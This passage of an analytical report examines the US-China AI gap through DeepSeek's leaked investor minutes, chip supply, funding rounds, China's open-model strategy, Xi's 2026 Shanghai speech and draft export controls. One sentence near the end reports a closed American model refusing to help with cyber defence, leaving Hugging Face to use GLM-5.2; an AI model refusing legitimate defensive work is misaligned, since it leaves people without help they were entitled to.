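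The minutes are probably genuine, though not reliable word for word. The best evidence comes from 李 and 温, who wrote that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents and dated the meeting to May. DeepSeek did not answer their questions. Bloomberg's reporters had not verified the document either, but people familiar with the matter told them that Liang was frustrated by the online reports about his comments (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Later coverage, up to a November report on DeepSeek's investors, does not mention the company confirming or denying the minutes.

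Some passages seem to have been mistranscribed from a recording. In the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, an investor asks about matching "the MILES/office level" in coding. The investor probably said Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models. If so, Liang was fairly certain of matching Opus but saw matching Mythos only as a goal.

Liang's central claim was that the differences in talent, models and applications could all be put down to compute. Zhang reported four figures from the minutes:

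- DeepSeek was about 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies.
- It had achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute.
- It aimed to cut the lag to three to six months.
- It had compute equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it delivered in the previous two months.

Liang's figure for the lag is much less definite in Chinese. In the extracts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says that "we" may be 12 months behind the United States, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and then that the gap is "simply" two years. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gave a range of six to 18 months and applied it to the whole Chinese industry. Liang was evidently talking off the cuff, and 12 to 18 months should not be treated as a measurement. That range is longer than CAISI's estimates of six to eight months, and far longer than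 the lag given by Zhang Yaqin, the Tsinghua dean.

Liang's figure of one-twentieth is easier to check. It is close to the 18-fold difference that Epoch AI estimated between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and it falls within the range Lin Junyang gave. Liang did not say whether he meant training runs or all the chips a company owns.

### How a lag saves compute

Comparable results with one-twentieth of the compute sounds as if DeepSeek is 20 times as efficient as its rivals. Part of the saving comes from arriving later, because methods improve and the compute needed to reach a given level falls every year. If it falls by a factor of *f* each year, a company that reaches the level *t* years after the first one needs

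compute needed = original compute ÷ *f*ᵗ

Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is 4. A developer 18 months behind then needs only one-eighth of the original compute. If DeepSeek used one-twentieth, its own engineers would account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

By the same calculation, cutting the lag to six months would be hard, because waiting six months only halves the compute needed. With the same skill, DeepSeek would need one-fifth of its rivals' compute, four times its present share of one-twentieth. For a lag of three months, it would need more than a quarter. Since the American companies are also buying chips, the number of chips DeepSeek has would need to grow even faster than its share.

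Liang seems to have understood this. In the Chinese extracts, he says DeepSeek wants to change its story from two years behind with one-twentieth of the compute to three or six months behind with 几分之一 (a fraction between a half and a tenth). This target therefore assumes a much larger share of the world's chips. English reports left out the compute, which made the target sound like a promise to catch up through cleverness alone.

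### What DeepSeek could afford

Liang told investors that DeepSeek could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all 50 billion yuan it was raising. He compared models by their active parameters, the part of the network used to process any one word. He said the largest model in the world has about 800 billion, while the largest Chinese ones have tens of billions. American companies do not publish these numbers, so the 800 billion is presumably an estimate.

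Liang thought such a model would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for training alone. For 50,000 chips, 50 billion yuan works out to 1 million yuan per chip. In October, Chinese sellers were asking about 750,000 yuan per chip for servers with the much older H200, so his claim is plausible at Chinese prices. The export controls thus caused part of DeepSeek's shortage of money, because scarcity had raised the price of every chip that reached China.

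If Liang was counting in H100s, the 20,000 H-series equivalents would still be enough to complete a training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in about three months, provided DeepSeek used them for nothing else.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

DeepSeek was also working with Huawei to make its models run well on Ascend chips. To depend less on Nvidia's CUDA, it wrote some of its code in TileLang, a programming language that Zhang attributed to DeepSeek and 凤凰网科技 attributed to a team at Peking University. Zhang reported that using TileLang reduced performance by only 1 or 2 percent. Liang expected everyone to see within a year that the software for Chinese chips was good enough, partly because AI could now write much of it. If he is right, one of the main obstacles that Blablová and Rahman described in 2025 is disappearing.

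Liang said that Huawei's 950 SuperPod, which links many chips together, could replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems at a slightly higher price. But four Huawei chips were needed to do the work of one Nvidia chip, and they arrived two years later. He would write off an Nvidia chip over five years and a Huawei chip over three at most, because after that the Huawei chip would use too much electricity for the work it did. Even if the two systems cost the same to buy, Huawei's would cost two-thirds more per year of use.

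The worst constraint was how many chips Huawei could make. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated about 16,000 of the 950s to DeepSeek, 8 percent of the number Liang said he would need for one very large model. He told investors that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to support Chinese hardware. He said the larger internet companies needed them more, since DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China. He would buy as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price, and thought the money was better spent on Nvidia chips than left in the bank.

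This account of self-reliance is more candid than any official's. Liang was helping to build the Chinese alternative while relying on American chips for the work that mattered most to him. His investors had doubts even about the alternative. ChinaTalk found that they asked more about training on Chinese chips than about anything else.

### Was compute really the whole gap?

Liang also attributed the gap to data at the same meeting. DeepSeek needed experts to write and check training examples, and half of its core researchers were doing this work. He said in one answer that the company could not afford to do it on the American scale, but in another that money had little to do with it, because American companies had started earlier and Chinese ones needed time. He expected the problem to be mostly solved within a year.

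He also complained that China had too many companies building large models. The United States had perhaps three, he said, so its resources were concentrated, while Chinese companies all did the same work with a few chips each. This argument is still about compute, but more chips would help China little if it kept dividing them among dozens of developers.

DeepSeek's own history is the best objection to the view that compute explains the gap. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are far richer and had access to plenty of chips, yet DeepSeek was the company that surprised Silicon Valley in 2025. Compute cannot explain that difference between Chinese companies, but it better explains the gap between China as a whole and the United States, where the difference in compute is much larger. Liang also gave a plausible reason why a shortage of chips could look like a shortage of talent. He said Chinese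 and American researchers were much the same, but those with more compute had more chances to learn.

Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) summarized the minutes as showing that compute was the only thing holding back China's best developers. This fairly reflects what Liang stressed, but it omits the points about data and duplicated work.

### Research freedom or more chips

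The two statements imply different policies. If Chinese companies mainly lack originality, the government should pay for basic research without demanding quick results, and give young researchers access to large computers. Giving companies extra money would do little good, because cautious ones would spend it on copying. If they mainly lack compute, the government should allow more imports, help Huawei and its suppliers produce more, and make it easier for AI companies to raise capital.

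The policies conflict when chips are scarce. The efficient response to a shortage is to give most of the chips to a few leading companies, and Liang expected the industry to shrink to three or four serious competitors anyway. But an official choosing those companies in 2023 would have been unlikely to pick DeepSeek, a new company owned by a hedge fund. DeepSeek could start without official approval because the fund, High-Flyer, already had its own chips. A policy that followed Liang's 2026 diagnosis too strictly could keep a similar company from getting started.

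### Did Liang change his mind?

| Subject | Interview, July 2024 | Minutes, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main difference from the US | Originality | Compute |
| Money | Never the problem | Too little to train the largest models |
| Chips | US bans are the problem | Buy as many as possible; support Huawei |
| People | Too little confidence, poor organisation | Almost no difference |
| Open models | Will not switch to closed | Even the strongest will probably be open |

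His view of chips hardly changed, but his emphasis did, partly because he was addressing a different audience. In 2024 he was speaking to a journalist, had no plans to raise money and wanted to attract researchers, who he said were drawn to the hardest problems. In 2026 he was speaking to people with billions of yuan to invest, who could pay for chips but do little about a lack of originality.

He also still held to his earlier diagnosis. According to the minutes, DeepSeek's employees could spend about half their time on whatever they liked. He thought the next great advance would be continual learning, in which models keep learning as people do, and that exploratory work on it needed many ideas and very few chips.

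He does seem to have changed his mind about taking outside money, though. In March 2025, two months after R1, he was turning investors away because he feared they might interfere with open models, according to Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment*. A year later he was looking for investors, and he put 20 billion yuan of his own into the round. The size of that investment suggests he wasn't arguing only to please an audience. The most likely reason for the change is that the largest models had become much more expensive, while R1 had removed most doubts about whether a Chinese company could do original work.

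### Who paid

DeepSeek began its first outside funding round in April 2026 and closed it in late May or June, depending on the report. It raised a little over 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion. The outside investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL, JD.com, NetEase and the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund.

The state fund invested less than early reports suggested. In May the cryptocurrency exchange CoinEx relayed a report from The Information that the fund would probably be the second-largest investor. But in July the company register listed the fund as owning 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). The newspaper used other investors' announcements to estimate that DeepSeek was worth 320 to 350 billion yuan after the round. At that valuation the fund's stake cost between 0.9 and 1 billion yuan, less than 2 percent of the money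 raised. Liang had told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", probably meaning that it would not rescue DeepSeek if the business failed.

A second funding round was under way within weeks, and the leak disrupted it. In late July DeepSeek told some investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because of Liang's frustration, according to Fan and Li. By 5 August it had reportedly reopened talks, seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round*, 2026).

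In November the company register showed 31 new investors in the vehicle for the second round, including the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) cited media reports that the round had raised about 105.5 billion yuan, 27 percent of it state capital. DeepSeek had not commented on the amounts. If the reports are right, state investors put in about 28 billion yuan, about 30 times what the AI fund had paid for its stake in the first round.

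Together the two rounds would raise about 156 billion yuan, three times the sum Liang had said would not pay for one of the largest models. Lack of money therefore explained DeepSeek's lag much less well in November than in May, and the supply of chips, which Beijing itself was still restricting, mattered more.

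## The July 2026 World AI Conference and the case for open models

Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that even its strongest models would probably be open. Most leading Chinese developers publish models too. When people in China think the country is behind, they defend the practice by arguing that its companies can catch up faster if they share their work, and when they think it is nearly level, they argue that free models will win customers and influence abroad.

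### Sharing work to catch up

The State Council made open source a principle of its 2017 AI plan, years before any Chinese model was popular abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes this as a latecomer's policy. Officials wanted AI to spread quickly through the economy without making companies dependent on foreign technology, and a free model that anyone can adapt helps with both.

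Sharing models also saves work. DeepSeek built one of its smaller reasoning models on Alibaba's Qwen instead of training a new base model, and reported that this model could outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to caption videos, and in late 2025 the captioning model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax became known through free models, which helped them hire and raise money.

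Sharing models partly solves the problem of duplicated work that Liang had complained about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each have 5 units of compute and that a good base model takes 3 units to train. If all ten train their own, they use 30 of their 50 units on nearly identical models. If one company trains the model and publishes it, the other nine can use the 27 units they save on other work. But those savings are spread over nine companies, so no single company can train a model that needs 20 units, while an American company with 100 units can.

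Americans can also download Chinese models and read Chinese papers. Luong notes that DeepSeek helped to popularise two techniques that are now standard in leading models everywhere. If a published method doubles everyone's efficiency, the effective compute ratio between an American company and a Chinese one does not change. Publishing narrows the gap only when Chinese companies learn more from it than American ones do, for instance because the Americans had already found an equally good method and kept it secret. The country that is behind is more likely to be the one that learns more.

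### Alibaba's case on state television

On 25 January 2026, two weeks after the AGI-Next summit, state television's finance channel broadcast a discussion of why Chinese models were becoming "a global AI foundation". Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* has an English transcript. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, said that "we" had gone from followers to the global first tier in two years. At the summit, Zhou's colleague Lin Junyang had given a Chinese company a 20 percent chance of leading the world within three to five years. The two statements could both be true, since a company can be in the first tier without leading it, but they leave very different impressions.

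The host asked why Alibaba still gave models away when Meta was returning to closed ones. Zhou answered that few companies could afford the necessary compute, so the most advanced technology might end up with a few very large companies. Zhou said open models let outside developers contribute ideas and let businesses experiment cheaply. Zhou also thought a large following would help Chinese models shape technical standards, and said developers had already made around 180,000 adapted versions of Qwen.

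Alibaba's customers gave more practical reasons. Qian Dongqi, chairman of the robot vacuum maker Ecovacs, said the company could modify Qwen and run it partly on its own computers, which was more secure. Qian also found Chinese models much better value than foreign ones. Wang Qian, the founder of a robotics company, builds models for the physical world and takes their language ability and some of their vision from Qwen. Wang said this would be impossible with a closed model, which a company cannot modify or build into its own. Wang also thought China had caught up with the United States in talent and frontier research, though gaps remained in computing power and semiconductors.

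These are good reasons to choose an open model, even though the guests were all Alibaba executives or users of its technology. They explain less well why Alibaba publishes Qwen. Alibaba can give a model away and still earn money from it, because it rents out the computers on which many customers run its models. Ecovacs had spent about 1 million yuan on calls to large models in three months, and Qian thought the figure could reach 10 million in 2026.

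Open models reduce dependence on American suppliers more for some Chinese companies than for others. A company with Qwen's weights on its own computers can keep using them whatever Washington or Alibaba decides. Developers who train the largest models are in a weaker position. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier training in China still relied largely on advanced foreign chips, which companies reached through partners abroad. But open models help Chinese chipmakers, whose engineers can adapt hardware to a model without waiting for its developer. At the conference, Triolo saw Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren and others displaying clusters of chips labelled as ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

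### Data from factories

Luong describes sharing among developers as the first of two feedback loops. The second involves factories, warehouses and robots, and could benefit China even if its best models stay behind the American ones.

A factory trains a small version of an open model for one job, such as spotting defects on a production line, and runs it on fairly cheap hardware. As the model works, cameras and machines record data that nobody could collect from the internet, and engineers use that data to improve the model. The better model can take on more jobs, which produce more data. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong whose high-definition cameras helped AI improve quality inspection. Equipment repair rates fell by 20 percent, saving more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

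The data in this account come mainly from China's own industry. If a Brazilian company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the model does not automatically send anything back to China, but a developer that hosts a model for customers can see what they ask it.

Luong argues that if small models turn out to matter most, American export controls have the wrong target. The controls restrict chips for training very large models, and a defect detector does not need those chips. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argued that small models could handle most of the subtasks in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. Chinese policy also encourages companies to collect data. Since 2023, accounting rules have allowed them to list qualifying data as an asset.

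The argument is weak where it moves from one factory's data to a national advantage. A manufacturer that has improved its own inspection model has little reason to give the data to Alibaba, let alone to a competitor. Luong acknowledges that data laws limit sharing, and cites a *People's Daily* article of April 2025 in which Tang Jie called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The Guangdong case shows a useful saving at one plant, but no improvement in anyone else's model. The argument is stronger for robotics, where companies such as AgiBot have published training data. China's main advantage here is its number of factories, and a cheap closed model could also exploit much of that advantage.

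### What Xi said in Shanghai

Using open models to gain influence abroad requires models that foreigners want, and by 2026 China had them. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study by OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many different models. The study found that Chinese open models' share of use on the service rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the Chinese share of all AI use was probably much lower. The figures also measure popularity rather than quality, and Tang Jie had warned in January against reading too much into success among open models.

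Xi Jinping gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, nine days after addressing China's scientists. It was his first keynote in the conference's nine-year history. His earlier speeches on AI had mostly been to closed Politburo sessions, but the government published the full text of this one.

In the official English version of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Premier Li Qiang had said much the same at the previous year's conference, according to China Daily. Xi said nothing else specifically about open source, and he did not promise that Chinese companies would keep releasing their best models. But in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium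 China thought the speech showed that Beijing was not ready to abandon open source.

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that many people think the term "open source" should apply only to models whose developers share the training data and code as well as the weights, which few do. With the weights alone, a foreign company can run and adapt a Chinese model, but it can't work out exactly how to build the next one.

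Xi asked how everyone could benefit from AI "when the divide keeps widening", referring to the divide between countries that have AI and countries that do not. The Chinese text in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a bilingual version from Sinocism, uses 鸿沟 (*honggou*), meaning a chasm, rather than *chaju*, the word for the gap that Xi told officials to face in April 2025. Xi placed China among the countries that could help. He wanted richer countries and China to work with the Global South to bridge the divide and avoid a "new historical injustice".

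Xi also asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to reject putting one country's security above that of others. He mentioned the United States only as the place where researchers had proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years earlier. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, for the German broadcaster DW, Zheng (2026) interpreted his appeal as a challenge to American dominance, which seems right given Washington's chip controls.

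The speech contains no figure for the gap between Chinese and American models. It puts China's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more, which is roughly the State Council's 2017 target for 2030. China appears to have reached that target about four years early, though the new category has a different name and may include more than the 2017 one.

Xi's case for openness holds even if China trails the United States. A government that cannot afford the best American model may be glad of a free one that is six months older. Running the free model is harder than obtaining it. Moonshot's new Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Even in a very compact format, at half a byte each, they need 1.4 trillion bytes of memory, and a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has only about 1.1 trillion. For most poor countries, smaller models or rented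 access would be more useful than K3's weights.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to Graylin and colleagues, the reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, and Xi called its creation an important milestone in the history of AI.

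Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and promised to let 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. He also announced cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. The training offer is modest, because if 100 countries took part, each would get an average of ten places a year.

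Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society considered two explanations of WAICO. China might be building a rival to the United Nations, which had held its own first global meeting on AI governance in Geneva ten days earlier. Or it might be adding to the UN's work, since both want to give poorer countries training and computing power. Graylin thought Beijing intended to compete but that much of the actual work would complement the UN's, and recommended that Western countries take part as observers.

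Schaefer saw the offer as a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She found it more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up such bodies, which had not been very successful, but she wanted to see more countries join. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubted that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. For example, she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to avoid depending on Chinese language models by developing one from its own data and in its own script.

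### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that K3 would be the largest open model in the world once Moonshot published the weights, which the company promised for 27 July. Moonshot said that K3 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some areas.

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its index, behind those two models and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 scored 57 points, but this is not comparable with the 46 that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored in October because the firm has since changed its tests. On a test of professional work that uses Elo ratings, K3 had 1,668 points and Fable 5 had 1,760, which means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 times in 100. They would prefer K3's work to that of Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, about 94 times in 100.

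K3 also ranked first on an automation test, but it was much further behind the best American models on the simulated cyberattack that the British and American institutes used. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks and popular demonstrations might overstate the model's reliability.

One member of Moonshot's staff was less cautious than the company's written statement, telling Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, "This is the next DeepSeek moment!" Sacks, who described the visit in the DigiChina collection, found Moonshot's stand rather bare. Visitors who followed the company on a Chinese social network had a chance to win free use of its models.

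The launch alarmed Washington and suited Xi's message so well that DigiChina called it "seemingly coordinated" with the conference. The main evidence for coordination is the date, but Moonshot had its own reason to launch while much of the industry was in Shanghai, and Z.ai had also released GLM-5.2 in the weeks before. Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reported a warm response to the speech from companies and experts in China and abroad.

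### Paying for free models

Schaefer said the cost of training their best models and the danger of releasing them might prevent Chinese companies from keeping those models open. On cost, Wang Qian had told the television audience in January that steady gains in a model's intelligence require exponentially growing resources. A company that has to raise several times as much money for each new model will find it harder to give that model away.

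Chinese customers provide little of that money. Graylin heard in Shanghai that people in China paid for video generation but hardly at all for text models and general assistants. A growing share of Chinese developers' revenue came from abroad. The foreigners Xi hopes to impress with free models are therefore the customers most likely to pay, and any who download the weights may stop paying the developer.

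A shortage of chips changes this calculation somewhat. Zheng reported that Chinese companies lacked the hardware to serve growing demand. When a foreign company runs K3 on its own chips, Moonshot gains a user without using its scarce hardware, although it earns little or nothing directly. The strategy makes less sense for a company with enough chips to serve those users itself. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, also linked companies' wish for more users to their decision to keep models open.

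Companies differ in how long they can afford to release open models. Alibaba has a large cloud business, but by July it was keeping some models closed, which other developers described to Graylin as a commercial decision. Moonshot has no cloud business of that size. DeepSeek planned to stay open, but Graylin thought it had no conventional business model and that its valuation partly reflected an expectation of state support. Liang had told investors not to count on that support.

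Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, does not think the strategy depends on whether future models are open. In the report from Shanghai, Loke described openness as a long-term commitment to sharing know-how, infrastructure and resources so that others can build and own AI. If Loke is right, Beijing could let companies close their flagship models and still call its strategy open. But closed models would lack what Qian and Wang valued most about Qwen, which was being able to modify it and run it themselves.

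### Xi on loss of control

A developer that releases a powerful model also cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. Xi told the Shanghai audience that AI must always remain under human control and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, connected this emphasis to the gap. Lu argued that when Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. As Chinese models approached the frontier, leaders emphasized safety more in their speeches. They also had more reason to show other countries that they took the danger seriously, especially where Chinese companies hoped to find users. Lu left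 open whether action would follow.

The timing fits this explanation, but American progress could account for it equally well. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, described Chinese officials as worried by Anthropic's Mythos, which had shown how much AI could speed up cyberattacks. Leaders frightened by an American model would have started talking about safety even if their own companies had been three years behind.

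It is also unclear what Xi meant by loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS noted that this was his first known use of the phrase (失控, *shikong*) about AI. He had raised similar worries about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broad meaning of control, in which people keep their judgment and power as AI spreads. Western researchers usually use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that developers cannot stop an AI system from pursuing aims they did not intend.

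Arcesati thought Xi might have been pointing to the narrower worry when he distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. Triolo considered the speech groundbreaking, and reported that a leading safety researcher had joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Graylin left the same conference with a different impression. Contacts close to the regulators told him that safety mostly meant security and control of information, and the companies he spoke to gave loss of control almost no priority.

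Evidence about Chinese institutions partly supports both accounts. Triolo described a growing network of organisations that test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has the skills because it builds large models itself. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal power to demand a company's model before release. Until some organisation has that power, a dangerous open model could be downloaded worldwide before anyone independent has tested it.

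Several Chinese developers told Graylin that if the United States cared about safety, it would sell them more chips, because a company short of compute was more likely to cut corners on testing. The premise is plausible, but the argument also needs some assurance that the extra chips would go to testing, since a company under commercial pressure could easily use them to serve customers instead.

Open models can also improve security. Loke cited a cyber incident in which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for defence after a closed American model refused to help.

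### Beijing considers limits on exports

In July, while Xi was preparing to praise openness, Chinese officials were discussing limits on it. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, said officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, noted that the proposals covered both open and closed models, with simple licences for weaker models and closer supervision of stronger ones.

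Yet company leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. He suggested that officials might not have told them about the planned restrictions, that the government might be divided, or that the restrictions might be narrower than the reports implied.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that mostly supports the last explanation. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises how Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, explained the rules.

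| Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export ban | Large models trained on China's "core data"; agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Restriction | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size; large models above the size or capability limits; agents above a set performance level |
| No restriction | Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces; technology that is already public |

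Large models would face restrictions if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for capability. Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the largest Chinese training run in public data for 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the training limit. K3 exceeds the parameter limit, and its third place in July would also have met the ranking criterion, although it is unclear from the published accounts whose ranking would count.

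The top-ten rule ties the restrictions to the gap. If China's best models were far behind, hardly any would need permission on grounds of capability, and more will need it as Chinese companies catch up. A narrower gap strengthens the case for openness, because foreigners want the models, but also the case for control, because China has more to lose. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) made the second argument, citing experts who said that China, which once relied on imported technology, now also exports its own and must stop core technologies from leaking abroad. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presented the draft as compatible with "high-level openness".

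The commerce ministry also cited safety, pointing to AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. But the ban on models trained on core data and the limits on chip design have more to do with protecting secrets. In July, Arcesati had wondered whether talk of export controls came from fear of uncontrollable AI or fear of losing know-how. Judging by the draft, the second fear was at least as important. The draft also makes Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security harder to defend. A spokesperson said the draft did not target any country. American officials have often said the same about their own controls, though less convincingly.

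Under the draft, a company would need permission to publish the weights of a restricted model but not to sell access to it over the internet, although the ministries promise simplified licences for open-source exports. Commercial pressure already pushes companies towards selling access instead of publishing weights. Foreign customers could still use the strongest Chinese models as a service, but would be less certain of being able to download them.

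Companies had to register certain exports from the day the draft appeared. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately commented. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued final rules by early December.

MiniMax's clearance is weak evidence that Beijing means to keep China's best models open, because the company's open models at the start of the year had 230 billion parameters, far below the limit. Moonshot had not published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro as of late October. If that model is as large as K3, Moonshot would need permission under the draft to release it, and receiving that permission would be much stronger evidence.

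## How Chinese state media report the gap

On 9 October 2026, a week before Beijing published its draft export rules, China Daily told its mostly foreign readers that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by only about 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The reporter, Cheng Yu, called the gap the lowest on record and took the figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the American financial news company Bloomberg.

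### Where the 3 percent comes from

According to *美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), from the Shanghai news and commentary site Guancha (观察者网), the scores in the Bloomberg Intelligence report came from LiveBench, which grades models on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best American model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of the American score. *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026), a Spanish news agency story on the Cuban site 14ymedio, identifies the American model as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

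The 3 percent figure therefore compares two models on one test. V4.1 Flash came sixth on LiveBench, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. On the same scores, DeepSeek's model lost 14 percent more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6 out of 100).

The trend is better evidence than the latest reading. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives an earlier Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 percent in June and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. A fall from 15 to 3 percent within a year suggests real progress by Chinese companies. But the 3 percent reading came just after a Chinese release, when the gap is likely to be smallest, and the next strong American model could widen it again.

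Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, concluded that V4.1 Flash was comparable to the leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lea thought China's progress raised further doubts about how long the United States could keep its technological lead, and expected Chinese companies to gain market share. One test is too little evidence to support the doubts about the American lead. Chinese companies could gain market share even without matching American models, since many customers will accept a slightly weaker model at a lower price.

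Lea also warned that rankings change, that a high-scoring company may still struggle to make money, and that American regulators might restrict or even ban Chinese models. In China, more than 1,100 language models were competing for business with thin profit margins, and Lea thought the Chinese industry might not become profitable until 2030.

### What China Daily left out

Cheng reported Lea's doubts about the American lead and the prediction about market share, but left out these warnings. The article does not name LiveBench or give the two scores, so a reader could easily think Bloomberg Intelligence had compared the two countries' models across many tests.

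Cheng did have other evidence. Artificial Analysis had placed models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot close to the frontier. V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, handling about 85 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in 30 days, though usage depends on price as well as quality. Cheng could not have known that V4.1 Flash would be 45 percent behind the leading American model on the tests that Artificial Analysis adopted 18 days later.

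The article does not mention CAISI's estimates of a lag of six to eight months, which had been public for months. The Decoder had reported, in covering the May evaluation, that CAISI thought the gap was widening.

Further down in the article, Cheng cited a figure lower than the 3 percent, Stanford's finding that the American lead was 2.7 percent in March. Taken in order, the figures put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, 9 percent in May and 3 percent by October.

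Cheng did not explain that the two figures differ because Stanford's came from users' votes on Arena and Bloomberg Intelligence's came from a graded test. The Next Web reported March Arena ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model, a difference of 2.7 percent of the lower rating.

Later tests of professional work produced much larger gaps between almost the same two models. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, AI agents had to investigate clients' records, notice problems the clients might have missed and produce reliable tax work. Fable 5.1 passed 9.6 percent of its attempts and an updated V4.1 Flash passed 1.2 percent, a relative gap of 88 percent. The pass mark exaggerates the difference because agents must meet 95 percent of the grading criteria, so one that meets 90 percent still fails.

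The size of the gap can depend as much on the choice of Chinese model as on the choice of test. On a similar test of legal work, Surge AI gave the DeepSeek model 2.8 percent, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 22 percent and Fable 5.1 22.5 percent. Kimi's score was 2 percent lower than Fable 5.1's and 17 percent lower than that of the newer Fable 5.2.

### Zhang Yaqin's two to three months

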